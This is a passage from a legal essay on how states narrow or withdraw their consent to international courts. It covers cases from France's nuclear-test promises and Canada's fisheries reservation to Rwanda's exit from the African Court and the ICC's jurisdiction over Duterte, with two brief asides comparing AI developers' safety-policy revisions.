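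These are good reasons for wanting the cases to end, but they do not show that France intended to bind itself. The 1986 chamber came closer, reasoning that if France had wanted to commit itself without conceding that its tests were unlawful, it would have had to do so by public announcement. That explains why the absence of an agreement did not count against Australia, but it still does not show that France wanted to commit itself.

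The majority's better defence is that courts judge intention by outward signs. De Castro himself thought the French authorities could foresee how their statements might affect the proceedings. A government that makes such statements while a court is considering its case, and benefits when the case ends, has little ground to complain if the court treats them as binding. On this view, the rule protects those who hear a promise, whatever the speaker privately intended.

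Later judgments and the Commission's principles still rely on the rule. But the French episode is weak evidence of how well the rule would restrain a government that wanted to break its promise. France had already developed underground testing when it made its announcements, so the promise matched its plans. France never resumed testing in the atmosphere.

### Promises made to avoid a court order

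States now use the rule deliberately. Ramsden (2026), in *Not a Moot Point*, describes how governments facing human rights cases have offered the ICJ assurances, usually to avoid interim measures. In 2009 Belgium asked the Court to make Senegal keep Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, in the country while the two states litigated over his prosecution. A judge asked whether Senegal would give a solemn assurance that Habré would not leave. Senegal did, and the Court did not order interim measures.

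The court has since become more demanding about states' promises. In 2020 it found Myanmar's assurances about the Rohingya insufficient, noting the lack of concrete measures and citing UN findings on Myanmar's conduct. In November 2023 it accepted that Azerbaijan's detailed undertakings about ethnic Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh were binding, but held that they reduced the risk of irreparable harm without removing it. Its order included some of the things Azerbaijan had already promised. Judge Koroma objected that under the 1974 judgments a court should not assume that a state will break its word.

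Ramsden welcomes the change, because a respondent can otherwise use a promise to escape scrutiny. He wants the ICJ to adopt an explicit test modelled on the one used by the European Court of Human Rights, which considers, among other things, whether the state clearly admits a violation and how it proposes to remedy it. France would have failed on the first point, since it always maintained that its nuclear tests were lawful.

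An assurance can still be enough when the promise is narrow and easy to check. After Ecuadorian police raided Mexico's embassy in Quito in April 2024, Ecuador offered to protect the building and its archives "as a measure of goodwill" and agreed that the Court could record this in an order (International Court of Justice, 2024). The judges held the assurances binding and declined to order interim measures. Judge Gómez Robledo explained in a declaration attached to the International Court of Justice's *The Court finds that the circumstances do not require the exercise* (2024) that he voted with them because of the assurances' importance.

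### Estoppel and the need for reliance

Estoppel can also hold a state to its word. Unlike a unilateral declaration, it depends on the other side's detrimental reliance, and the speaker need not have meant to take on an obligation. (National legal systems have their own versions, some of which can apply to companies.)

In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the ICJ set a high standard for binding a state through its conduct and public statements. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed under a rule in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but never ratified. They argued that West Germany had accepted the rule through its conduct and statements. In a passage that Rubin quotes, the judges answered that only estoppel could support this argument. West Germany would have had to show its acceptance clearly and consistently, and Denmark or the Netherlands would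 have had to rely on that acceptance and, as a result, change position to its detriment or suffer some other harm. The judges found no evidence of this.

Canada's estoppel argument failed for a different reason in the Gulf of Maine case of 1984, which concerned its maritime boundary with the United States. Canada had issued oil and gas permits for part of the disputed seabed, and it pointed to a 1965 letter in which an official of the US Bureau of Land Management had seemed to accept a median line. The chamber held that Canada could not treat a letter from an official at that level as the position of the United States on its international boundaries. The United States' estoppel argument against Nicaragua failed in the same year.

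Bolivia tried both doctrines against Chile. It had lost its coastline in a nineteenth-century war, and Chilean governments had repeatedly said they were willing to discuss giving it access to the Pacific. In 2013 Bolivia asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to rule that Chile had a duty to negotiate. The ICJ's *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) rejects separate arguments based on Chile's unilateral acts, estoppel and legitimate expectations. The judges read Chile's statements as expressions of willingness, not a legal undertaking. Estoppel failed because Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its position in reliance on those statements, to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage. Investors sometimes invoke legitimate expectations under treaties that promise fair treatment, but the judges found no general rule of international law that turns an expectation into an obligation.

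Estoppel claims do occasionally succeed. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal held Britain to specific promises it had made to Mauritius in 1965, when it detached the Chagos Archipelago from what was then its colony. One was to return the islands once Britain no longer needed them for defence. Britain had repeated the promises after Mauritius became independent, and Mauritius had relied on them. Bolivia cited many more statements, made over a longer period, but could not show a comparable promise or prove a loss.

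## Canada, Australia and Colombia: acting before the case is filed

France withdrew its consent too late to end the cases against it. Canada, Australia and Colombia each changed the jurisdiction they had accepted earlier in the process, when they could foresee a dispute but no opponent had filed a case. Canada avoided a judgment. Australia kept judges from ruling on its sea boundary but still had to face a conciliation commission. Colombia had promised a year's notice of withdrawal, and Nicaragua used that year to bring two more cases.

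### Declarations that can change overnight

The ICJ settled the basic rule in a dispute between Portugal and India. On 19 December 1955 Portugal deposited an optional clause declaration, and three days later it sued India for blocking its access to Portuguese enclaves inside Indian territory. The declaration contained a new kind of term that let Portugal exclude any category of dispute at any time, with effect from the moment it notified the UN.

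India objected that other states could never be sure what Portugal still accepted. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Chagla* supports that objection. Chagla granted that a state could limit its acceptance to six months or end it by notice alone, but he thought it quite different to keep a declaration in force while changing its scope. The majority saw no real difference, because a state that can end its declaration at once can also deposit a narrower one the same day, and India's own declaration allowed immediate termination.

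India also feared that Portugal might use the clause to pull out of a case already under way. In *Case Concerning Right of Passage over Indian Territory (Portugal v. India)* (1957), the International Court of Justice interpreted the clause as not allowing this. The judges presumed that a government intends its texts to comply with existing law, and under the Nottebohm ruling a state cannot withdraw its consent to a case once the case has been filed. Portugal's clause therefore applied only to disputes not yet filed.

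Many governments have since reserved the same freedom. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, examined the 73 declarations listed in November 2019. About 40 allowed the state to leave as soon as it notified the UN, and another four allowed it to amend its reservations at once. Only 16 required advance notice of termination, and 11 had no exit terms at all. Of the 25 made since 2000, 21 allowed immediate termination. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 declarations, excluding the one Iceland deposited in February 2026. Since the total has barely changed, a clear majority probably still allow immediate changes.

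This freedom can discourage negotiation. Vermeer and Akande describe a "race to the Hague", in which an applicant hurries to court before its opponent can leave, even though talks might have settled the dispute. They cite several states that acted before they could be sued. In 1954 Australia narrowed its declaration to avoid a case from Japan over pearl fishing, and Britain later excluded disputes with former members of the Commonwealth in case Mauritius left it to sue over the Chagos Islands.

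However, governments do not always change or withdraw their declarations when they expect a case. Australia reportedly knew around 1990 that Nauru and Portugal were about to sue it, and left its declaration alone. Changing a declaration to escape one opponent is politically damaging, and until a government decides to accept that damage, the state can still be sued. For this reason, Vermeer and Akande think a declaration that allows immediate exit is still better than none.

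### Canada and the *Estai*

Canada accepted that drawback in 1994. Its government feared that overfishing would wipe out the fish stocks off Newfoundland and blamed foreign ships working just outside Canada's 200-mile zone. On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, so Canada's legal basis for stopping the foreign ships was doubtful.

On 10 May 1994 Canada replaced its 1985 declaration with a new one. According to the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (Spain v. Canada)* (1998), the only difference was that the new declaration excluded disputes "arising out of or concerning" Canada's conservation and management measures for ships in a regulated area of the north-west Atlantic, and the enforcement of those measures. On the same day, the government introduced a bill allowing its officers to board and seize foreign fishing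 ships there. The bill became law two days later. A government news release described the new reservation as a temporary step "to preclude any challenge which might undermine Canada's ability to protect the stocks".

At first the new rules covered stateless ships and ships registered in countries such as Belize and Panama. Canada extended them to Spanish and Portuguese ships on 3 March 1995. Six days later, Canadian government vessels intercepted the *Estai*, a Spanish trawler, about 245 miles from the coast, seized it and arrested its master. Spain sued on 28 March.

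By then the old declaration had been gone for more than ten months. Spain could hardly have sued while it was in force, because Canada had not yet given its officers the power to seize Spanish ships. The Shultz letter had a similar purpose, but Canada, unlike the United States, had never promised to give notice. (An AI developer that rewrites its safety policy just before a model release benefits from the same order of events.)

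Spain accepted that states have wide freedom to narrow their declarations, so it disputed what the reservation meant. It argued that "conservation and management measures" could only mean lawful ones, citing the presumption from the Right of Passage case that a government intends its texts to comply with the law. Spain said that seizing its ship on the high seas was unlawful, so the dispute fell outside the reservation and the Court could hear it.

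The International Court of Justice rejected this argument. It read the reservation in its natural sense and in light of Canada's purpose, which was clear from the news release and the parliamentary debates. A reservation marks the limits of a state's consent, so the judges saw no reason to read it narrowly, even when it replaced a broader acceptance. They observed that states sometimes exclude a subject "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy". The presumption in the Right of Passage case concerned retroactive effect and did not require the Court to treat every excluded act as lawful.

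Spain's reading would also have defeated the purpose of the reservation. The Court would have had to decide whether the seizure was lawful, the question Canada had refused to submit, before it could determine whether it had jurisdiction. On 4 December 1998 the Court held by twelve votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. *The Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (Spain v. Canada), Judgment on Jurisdiction* (1999), a note on the case, lists the dissenters as Weeramantry, Bedjaoui, Ranjeva, Vereshchetin and Torres Bernárdez, the judge Spain had appointed.

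The ruling follows from the principle of consent, but it favors governments that doubt their own legal position. They have the strongest reason to exclude a subject from the court's jurisdiction, and they can do so before they act. The judges added that Canada remained responsible for any breach of Spain's rights, whether or not a court could hear the claim, but this was of limited use to Spain without a tribunal to establish the breach.

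Canada and the European Community settled the practical dispute in April 1995, long before the judgment. They agreed on catch limits and stricter inspection, and Canada promised to repeal the rules that applied to Spanish and Portuguese ships. Each side kept its own view of the law. Penny notes that the dispute also encouraged stronger international rules on fish stocks that cross national zones. Canada's conservation aim may therefore have been genuine, but the reservation it described as temporary is still in force, and Canada repeated it in its declaration of August 2023.

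### Australia and Timor-Leste

Australia acted even earlier, before its likely opponent was a state. East Timor was due to become independent on 20 May 2002, and large oil and gas fields lay under the sea between the two countries. On 22 March Australia replaced its optional clause declaration with one that excluded disputes over sea boundaries and over the exploitation of disputed areas. Vermeer and Akande report that it did so partly to keep Timor-Leste from suing.

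Australia had to close a second route to court. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it had joined in 1994, lets a member bring many disputes before a court or arbitral tribunal. Article 298 allows states to exclude boundary disputes at any time. Australia did so in the same month, which left Timor-Leste with no court it could ask for a boundary when it became independent.

Article 298 attaches a condition to the exclusion, however. A state that refuses a binding decision on its sea boundaries must still accept conciliation if negotiations have failed and the other side requests it. The procedure works as follows:

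- One state starts the process by notifying the other. It does not need the other's agreement, and the commission can continue even if that state stays away.
- Each side appoints two conciliators, and those four choose a chair.
- The commission decides any dispute over its own competence.
- It hears both sides and proposes terms in a report. The report does not bind them, but they must negotiate on the basis of it.

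Timor-Leste joined the convention only in 2013, so until then it had to bargain without this procedure. La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research group, says Australia was long unwilling to negotiate a permanent boundary. In a 2006 treaty, the two governments agreed to put their boundary claims aside for fifty years and to split equally the revenue from Greater Sunrise, the largest undeveloped gas field.

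Timor-Leste began compulsory conciliation with Australia on 11 April 2016, according to the government fact sheet *Timor-Leste's Conciliation with Australia on Maritime Boundaries* (Maritime Boundary Office, 2017). No state had used the procedure before. Australia argued that the 2006 treaty ruled out conciliation. The commission unanimously rejected the objection in September 2016, and Australia stayed in the process.

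The following January, Timor-Leste announced that it would end the 2006 treaty, and Australia accepted. Timor-Leste also dropped two arbitrations against Australia, one of which involved allegations that Australian agents had spied on its cabinet during the treaty negotiations. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2018), which administered the conciliation, reported that the governments reached agreement in Copenhagen on 30 August 2017 and signed a boundary treaty on 6 March 2018. The seabed boundary runs roughly midway between the two coasts for much of its length, as Timor-Leste had wanted. Timor-Leste's share of the revenue from Greater Sunrise rose from half to 70 or 80 per cent, depending on where the gas is piped.

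The University of Calgary's law blog, ABlawg, called this "an exceptionally successful conciliation exercise". The case shows that a state can gain a lot from a non-binding procedure, as long as the other side cannot prevent it from starting. But circumstances helped. Both governments wanted the gas field developed, and the spying allegations had embarrassed Australia. A government with less to gain from a settlement could have attended the hearings, received the report and refused to sign anything. By then, the exclusion had also benefited Australia for fourteen years.

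### Colombia and the Pact of Bogotá

Colombia first tried a quick exit on 5 December 2001, when it ended its optional clause declaration. Nicaragua sued it the next day over islands and waters in the Caribbean. The declaration had no exit terms, so the case raised the question of how much notice a state must give before ending an open-ended declaration. The Court did not need to answer it, because Colombia also belonged to the Pact of Bogotá, the American treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which gave the Court jurisdiction anyway.

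The Court decided the case on 19 November 2012. Colombia kept all the disputed islands, but Nicaragua won a large area of sea that Colombia had regarded as its own. Eight days later Colombia denounced the Pact. It had reason to expect more litigation, because Nicaragua had also claimed seabed further out and the Court had not drawn a boundary there.

Article LVI of the Pact governs withdrawal. Under its first paragraph, a state can leave on one year's notice, and the treaty remains in force for that state until the year ends. Under the second, withdrawal has no effect on procedures that began before the state sent its notice.

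Nicaragua filed two cases during the year. The first, on 16 September 2013, concerned the outer seabed. It filed the second on 26 November, the day before Colombia's membership was due to end, and accused Colombia of interfering in the waters Nicaragua had just won.

Colombia argued that both cases were filed too late. The second paragraph provides that a denunciation does not affect procedures begun before the notice, and Colombia inferred that it must affect those begun afterwards. Colombia had prepared this argument by declaring in its notice that the denunciation took effect "as of today" for any new procedure.

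In the International Court of Justice's *Alleged Violations of Sovereign Rights and Maritime Spaces in the Caribbean Sea* (2016), neither side disputed that the first paragraph alone would give the Court jurisdiction, because the Pact was still in force between the two states when Nicaragua filed. The Court had to decide whether the second paragraph took that jurisdiction away. The second paragraph covers only procedures begun before the notice and leaves later ones to the first.

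The judges accepted that a negative inference can be sound, but only if it fits the rest of the treaty, and they found that this one did not. The Pact consists largely of procedures for settling disputes, from mediation and conciliation to litigation and arbitration. If nobody could start any of them after a notice, most of the treaty would have no effect for the year it remained in force. That would also defeat its purpose, which is to have its members settle their disputes peacefully. The International Court of Justice unanimously rejected Colombia's objection, and did the same that day in *Question of the Delimitation of the Continental Shelf between Nicaragua and Colombia* (2016).

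Colombia's best argument was that this reading makes the second paragraph redundant, since the pending-case rule already protects procedures begun before a notice. But governments drafted the Pact in 1948, five years before the Nottebohm ruling, when an express sentence about pending cases could still remove doubt.

Nicaragua had time to file both cases because the Pact required a year's notice. If the period had been six months, as in the American declaration of 1946, it would have ended in May 2013, before Nicaragua filed either case. The year's notice also protected Nicaragua in a way that was less obvious at the time. In its final judgment of April 2022 on the alleged violations, the Court held by ten votes to five that it could consider incidents after Colombia had left the Pact, because they belonged to the same dispute. It found that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights and ordered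 Colombia to stop. Colombia won the other case in July 2023, when the Court rejected Nicaragua's claim to the outer seabed.

| State | Date of change | Notice required | What the opponent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 May 1994 | None | Spain sued on 28 March 1995 | No jurisdiction |
| Australia | 22 March 2002 | None | Timor-Leste began conciliation on 11 April 2016 | No court ruling, but a boundary treaty in 2018 |
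| Colombia | 27 November 2012 | One year | Nicaragua sued on 16 September and 26 November 2013 | Jurisdiction in both cases; Colombia lost one and won one |

### Making the opponent give a warning

The Court held Colombia to its year's notice but remarked that a state is free to write immediate withdrawal into an optional clause declaration. Britain has since gone further, and its amended declaration of 2017 requires six months' written notice of any claim against it. Latvia copied the requirement in 2019, Canada in 2023 and Germany in 2025. All four can also change their declarations with immediate effect, so they have six months after learning of a claim to decide whether to allow it.

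Canada adopted the requirement after Iran sued it without warning. On 26 June 2023 Iran accepted the Court's jurisdiction for the first time in over seventy years, but only for disputes about state immunity. It sued Canada on that subject the next day. The Right of Passage ruling permits this because a new declaration takes effect as soon as the state deposits it. Canada's new terms came two months later and cannot affect Iran's case. They also exclude suits by states that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before suing, which by itself would have blocked a suit like Iran's.

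British and Canadian officials defended the six-month warning as time for negotiation. Penny replies that neither government promised to stay in the system during those months, and that an opponent has less reason to compromise if it knows the other side can prevent a hearing. He concludes that Canada's acceptance is now compulsory in name only. The warning requirement may also hurt Canada when it wants to sue. Because the requirement limits the scope of Canada's consent, Canada's opponents can probably invoke it too, and those that can withdraw immediately could do so before Canada was able to sue.

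A government can require notice of a case without gaining the power to block it. Poland adopted the six-month requirement in 2024, but any change to its own declaration also takes six months, so it would have to act almost immediately after receiving notice to escape a case. Penny suggests Canada could solve most of the problem by giving up its right to withdraw once another state has notified it of a claim. Spain's 1990 declaration addresses the unfairness that troubled the dissenting judges in the Nicaragua case. Spain gives six months' notice before withdrawing, but states that promise less notice themselves get a shorter period or none.

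## Peru in 1999 and Rwanda in 2016: leaving human rights courts that had no exit rule

Peru and Rwanda had each joined a human rights treaty and, by a separate declaration, accepted a regional court's jurisdiction. Each later withdrew only the declaration, with cases pending. Neither treaty had a rule for that step, whereas the Pact of Bogotá set the notice Colombia had to give. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Peru could leave the court only by leaving the whole treaty. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights let Rwanda withdraw its declaration on one year's notice. Both courts kept jurisdiction over the pending cases.

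### Peru withdraws "immediately"

The Inter-American Court sits in Costa Rica and applies the American Convention on Human Rights. Individuals cannot sue there directly, but they can complain to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can take the case to the court if the state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Peru joined the convention in 1978 and accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1981 "for an unspecified period".

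In May 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered President Alberto Fujimori's government to retry four Chileans whom military judges had convicted of treason, but two other cases were more dangerous for Fujimori.

Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born Peruvian, owned just over half of the company that ran the television station Channel 2. In April 1997 the station reported torture by army intelligence agents and payments of millions to Vladimiro Montesinos, an adviser to the intelligence service. That July the government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship. Only Peruvians could own shares in television companies, so he lost control of the station. The Commission took his case to the court on 31 March 1999. On 2 July it filed the Constitutional Court case, on behalf of three judges whom Congress had dismissed after they ruled against Fujimori's plan to run for a third term.

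Peru deposited its withdrawal a week later, on 9 July. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ivcher-Bronstein v. Peru* (1999), the withdrawal was to take effect immediately and cover every case in which Peru had not yet answered the application. The Nottebohm ruling had set the cut-off at the day of filing. Peru wanted to move it to the day the defendant replies, which the defendant can delay. Peru had received Ivcher's application in May and appointed agents for the case in June. On 4 August its embassy returned the papers to the court.

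### Leaving the court means leaving the treaty

Both applications came before the withdrawal, so the pending-case rule alone would have been enough to keep them alive. The Commission made that argument first. On 24 September 1999 the judges unanimously went further and held that Peru could not withdraw its acceptance separately at all. Their main reasons were:

- The convention provides a way to accept the court but no way to take the acceptance back, and Peru's declaration did not add one. The only exit the convention offers is to denounce the whole treaty on one year's notice.
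- Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has a right to leave a treaty must normally leave all of it.
- The American Convention forbids any interpretation that would let a state suppress the rights it protects. Withdrawal from the court would deprive people in Peru of a guarantee they already had.
- States' practice at the ICJ was no guide. States there make promises to each other, whereas a human rights treaty protects individuals against their own governments.

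The Inter-American Court of Human Rights added that even if a state could withdraw its acceptance alone, it would have to give the twelve months' notice required by the Vienna Convention. It cited the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment in support, although it had just rejected any analogy with states' practice at the ICJ. The court ruled on its competence in the Constitutional Court case the same day (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 1999).

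Peru could fairly object that it had never agreed to this. It had accepted the court by a voluntary declaration, which the convention does not require of its members. A state may also accept the court only for a fixed period or for particular cases. A member can therefore be outside the court's jurisdiction before it makes a declaration or after a time-limited one expires. Yet the judges read the convention as barring a member from withdrawing an open-ended declaration, although no article contains that rule.

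The rule can also harm the people it is meant to protect, because a government determined to escape the court must leave the whole convention. Trinidad and Tobago had already denounced the convention in 1998 in a dispute over the death penalty, and Venezuela did so in 2012.

However, Peru could have set a time limit when it accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1981 and chose not to. The lack of an exit clause also doesn't imply a right to leave immediately. The judges therefore had good grounds for refusing to let the withdrawal take effect at once and for keeping both cases. Their claim that a state can leave the court only by leaving the whole treaty is the most doubtful part of the judgment, but neither case depended on it.

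### Peru returns after Fujimori

Peru sent the two judgments back. The *Note of September 28, 1999, from the Court to the Secretary General* (1999) expressed the judges' concern to the head of the Organization of American States. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, Peru also announced that it would not take part in the two cases or carry out a recent judgment.

But Peru still complied with the court in part. On 29 September 1999 the judges ruled in favour of a prisoner named Cesti Hurtado, and Peru released him on 10 November. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights counted this as partial compliance, with compensation still outstanding.

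Fujimori fled to Japan in November 2000, and Congress removed him from office. Under the interim government that followed, Ivcher regained his citizenship and the three judges returned to their posts. In January 2001 Peru formally cancelled its withdrawal. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided the merits of both cases within weeks and found violations in each. In Ivcher's case, the court based its jurisdiction on Peru's original acceptance, which in its view had never lapsed.

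Peru returned because its government changed, and there is little sign that the 1999 judgments caused that change. The judgments did keep the two cases open in the meantime, so the applicants did not have to start over and the new government could not treat the claims as closed.

### Rwanda withdraws days before a hearing

The African Court sits in Arusha, Tanzania, and its first judges took office in 2006. Individuals and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) can sue a state there directly only if the state has made a declaration under Article 34(6) of the court's founding protocol. Rwanda made one in 2013.

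Victoire Ingabire, a Rwandan opposition leader, returned home in 2010 after nearly 17 years abroad, hoping to register her party. Prosecutors charged her with spreading genocide ideology and aiding terrorism, among other offences, and in December 2013 the Supreme Court raised her prison sentence from eight years to fifteen. She sued Rwanda at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in October 2014. Rwanda responded in January 2015 without challenging the court's competence, according to a judge's opinion published by the court.

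The judges set a hearing for 4 March 2016. Rwanda's notice of withdrawal reached the African Union (AU) on 29 February. Rwanda then asked the court to suspend every case against it while the government reviewed the declaration, and did not appear at the hearing.

Rwanda's official explanation concerned another case, brought by a group of exiles. Rwanda complained that the court had given a hearing to a fugitive "genocide convict", according to Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026). AU Watch, which follows African Union institutions, says Ingabire's case apparently prompted the withdrawal. The timing supports that view, though Rwanda may well have had both cases in mind.

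In its written submissions Rwanda argued that only the AU Commission, where it had deposited its notice, could decide what the withdrawal meant. The judges disagreed, because the protocol gives the court the power to decide disputes about its own jurisdiction. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Ingabire Victoire Umuhoza v. Republic of Rwanda* contains their decision of 3 June 2016:

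| Issue | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May Rwanda withdraw its declaration? | Yes | Unanimous |
| When does the withdrawal take effect? | After one year, on 1 March 2017 | 9–2 |
| Does it end Ingabire's case? | No | Unanimous |

The judges treated the declaration as an optional, unilateral act that a state can separate from the protocol. A sovereign state keeps some discretion to withdraw such a commitment. But this declaration had given individuals and NGOs a right to sue, and a sudden withdrawal would take that right away, so Rwanda had to give notice. The judges chose one year because both the American Convention and Article 56 of the Vienna Convention use that period.

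Rwanda took no further part in the case. In its November 2017 judgment on the merits, the court held that Rwanda had violated Ingabire's freedom of expression and her right to a defence. She left prison in September 2018 under a presidential pardon, and the court awarded her compensation that December. The notice period mattered to people who had not yet filed, but it did not affect Ingabire's case because she had sued well before the withdrawal.

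Rwanda did not escape the court entirely, because it remained a party to the protocol, under which other states can still sue it. The Democratic Republic of Congo did so in August 2023, and in June 2025 the judges held that they could hear the case.

### Where did the one-year rule come from?

The African Court justified the one-year notice period carelessly. It quoted a passage from the Inter-American Court's Ivcher judgment as a holding that withdrawal requires a year's notice. *Individual Opinion of Judge Fatsah Ouguergouz* points out that the passage only summarised an argument by the Inter-American Commission. The Inter-American Court actually held that a state could not withdraw its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction while remaining in the American Convention on Human Rights, which contradicts the African Court's decision to let Rwanda withdraw its acceptance separately. But the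 Inter-American Court added that if separate withdrawal were possible, it would require twelve months' notice.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights handled the Vienna Convention no better. In June it ruled that the convention did not apply to Rwanda's declaration, then relied on the convention for the length of notice. In September its *Corrigendum to Ruling* (2016) rewrote the paragraph to say that the convention "can be applied by analogy". A court may use a corrigendum to correct a slip, but this one reversed a legal proposition after the decision.

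The two dissenters agreed that Rwanda had to give notice but thought a year was too long. *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Gerard Niyungeko and Augustino S.L. Ramadhani* notes that the European Convention on Human Rights requires six months' notice and a UN protocol on individual complaints only three. The majority had not explained why it preferred the American Convention's one-year period, and even Ingabire's lawyers had not firmly asked for a year. The dissenters would have applied the ICJ's test of a reasonable time and asked who needed protection. They wanted to protect people about to sue, including those who had just exhausted their remedies in Rwanda's courts, and thought six months would give them enough time to file.

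Ouguergouz gave a better defence of the majority's result, using the International Law Commission's test for arbitrary revocation. Rwanda had reserved no right to withdraw, and its circumstances had not fundamentally changed. An immediate exit would have left people who were about to sue without a remedy, so it would have been arbitrary, but a fair period of notice avoided this. He considered twelve months fair because the declaration was central to the system of protection. His reasoning explains well why notice was needed, but it does not show why six months would have been unfair.

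Ouguergouz also explained why the African judges could hardly have copied the Ivcher rule, under which a state could leave the court only by leaving the treaty. Peru could still do that because the American Convention has an exit clause. Neither the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights nor the African court's protocol has one. In 1981 Congo, Niger and the Central African Republic proposed adding an exit clause to the charter, with a year's notice, but ministers rejected it. Under the Ivcher rule, Rwanda might never have been able to leave the African court.

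Amnesty International criticises the ruling from the opposite side and thinks the judges gave states a freedom that the protocol does not allow. Article 34(6) says a state "shall" make the declaration, and the French and Portuguese texts are just as firm. The comparable clauses for the ICJ and the Inter-American Court use "may", a difference the judges overlooked when they called all these declarations optional. This textual argument is strong, but the protocol sets no deadline and bars individual petitions against any state that has not made the declaration, so the drafters evidently expected some members to delay. Only twelve of the 34 members have ever made the declaration.

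Rwanda had less reason to complain that the judges invented a rule. The ICJ had discussed reasonable notice in the Nicaragua case 29 years before Rwanda wrote its declaration, so the notice requirement had a basis in existing law, although the judges chose the exact period themselves. Rwanda's declaration required applicants to first exhaust their remedies in Rwandan courts, and Rwanda could also have added an exit clause or an end date.

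Judges have this kind of choice only when a text has no rule on leaving. AI developers' safety frameworks usually include terms for revising them, so a court asked to add a notice period would first have to explain why the developer's own terms were not enough.

### Whether a year's notice slowed departures

Four more states have withdrawn their declarations since the Rwanda ruling, each after decisions it disliked.

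| State | Withdrawal | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | November 2019 | The most cases and judgments of any state, many over unfair criminal trials |
| Benin | March 2020 | A record compensation award to a businessman, then an order halting property seizures |
| Côte d'Ivoire | April 2020 | An order to release detained opposition politicians |
| Tunisia | March 2025 | Rulings against presidential decrees that suspended parliament's powers and dismissed judges |

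Côte d'Ivoire sent its letter six days after the order. Tanzania accused the court of disregarding the conditions in its declaration, including that applicants exhaust local remedies. But Tanzania gave no evidence in its letter that the judges had admitted cases in breach of that condition. In 2019 people filed 25 complaints against Côte d'Ivoire and 14 against Benin, up from one to three against each in earlier years.

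None of the five states that withdrew reversed its decision during the year's notice, but individuals could still sue them in that time. The International Commission of Jurists' *Tunisia's withdrawal of individuals and NGOs access to the African Court* (2025) explains that Tunisia notified the AU on 7 March 2025, so individuals could sue it until 7 March 2026, and any case filed by then would continue as usual. The notice period did not guarantee compliance, however. Côte d'Ivoire was still under the court's jurisdiction when, the month before its presidential election of October 2020, the court ordered it to let Guillaume Soro, an exiled opposition leader, stand. The government refused.

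It is harder to tell whether the rule prevented any departures. Four states (Tunisia, Gambia, Niger and Guinea-Bissau) made declarations after the 2016 ruling, so the compulsory year's notice did not deter every state from joining. But four states, including Tunisia, also withdrew their declarations. Seven declarations remained in force in July 2026.

Most of the states that stayed had faced few cases. Of the court's 147 judgments on the merits, 104 concerned Tanzania, ten Benin, nine Mali and seven Côte d'Ivoire. Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire have left, while Mali is the main exception among the states that stayed. The court had decided three cases against Malawi, one against Ghana, and none against Gambia, Niger or Guinea-Bissau, all of which remain.

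*Rights Groups Say Sahel Countries' ICC Exit Betrays Victims* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have also given notice that they will leave the International Criminal Court, but all three still had their African Court declarations in July 2026. General hostility to international courts is therefore a poor explanation for which states leave the African Court, and adverse rulings are a better one.

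Tardzenyuy (2026), in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power*, concludes that a system that depends on states volunteering is fundamentally flawed. The record largely supports this, although by 2026 the court had decided almost 150 cases on the merits, nearly all brought under these declarations.

The Inter-American system has lost fewer members. Only Trinidad and Tobago and Venezuela have left by denouncing the convention, and no state has managed to withdraw its acceptance of the court alone. This may be partly because states have to give up more to leave. But the Commission also decides which complaints reach the Inter-American Court, so a government is less likely to face dozens of new cases in a single year. In Africa, a state can end direct suits by individuals and stay in the rest of the system. After Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire did so, the number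 of new complaints fell.

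## The Philippines and the International Criminal Court, 2018–2026: what counts as a pending matter

Ivcher and Ingabire already had cases before judges when Peru and Rwanda withdrew, so there was little doubt that those cases were pending. When the Philippines left the International Criminal Court (ICC), the court's Prosecutor had announced that she was looking into killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs", but she had not asked judges to authorise an investigation. Seven years after the withdrawal took effect, the court's appeal judges held by four votes to one that her early inquiry was enough to preserve the court's power to try Duterte.

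### From a preliminary examination to a trial

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, came into force for the Philippines on 1 November 2011. It allows the Prosecutor to act when a member state or the UN Security Council refers a situation to the court, or on the Prosecutor's own initiative. A Prosecutor who acts without a referral first conducts a preliminary examination to decide whether there is a reasonable basis for an investigation. If there is, the Prosecutor must ask a panel of judges, the Pre-Trial Chamber, to authorise one.

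The dates below, up to April 2026, come from the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2018 | The Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, announces a preliminary examination |
| 17 March 2018 | The Philippines notifies the UN that it is withdrawing |
| 17 March 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |
| 24 May 2021 | Bensouda asks the Pre-Trial Chamber to authorise an investigation |
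| 15 September 2021 | The chamber authorises it, for killings up to 16 March 2019 |
| March 2025 | The chamber issues a warrant, and the Philippines arrests Duterte and hands him over |
| 23 October 2025 | The chamber rules that the court has jurisdiction |
| 22 April 2026 | The Appeals Chamber upholds that ruling |
| 30 November 2026 | Duterte's trial opens |

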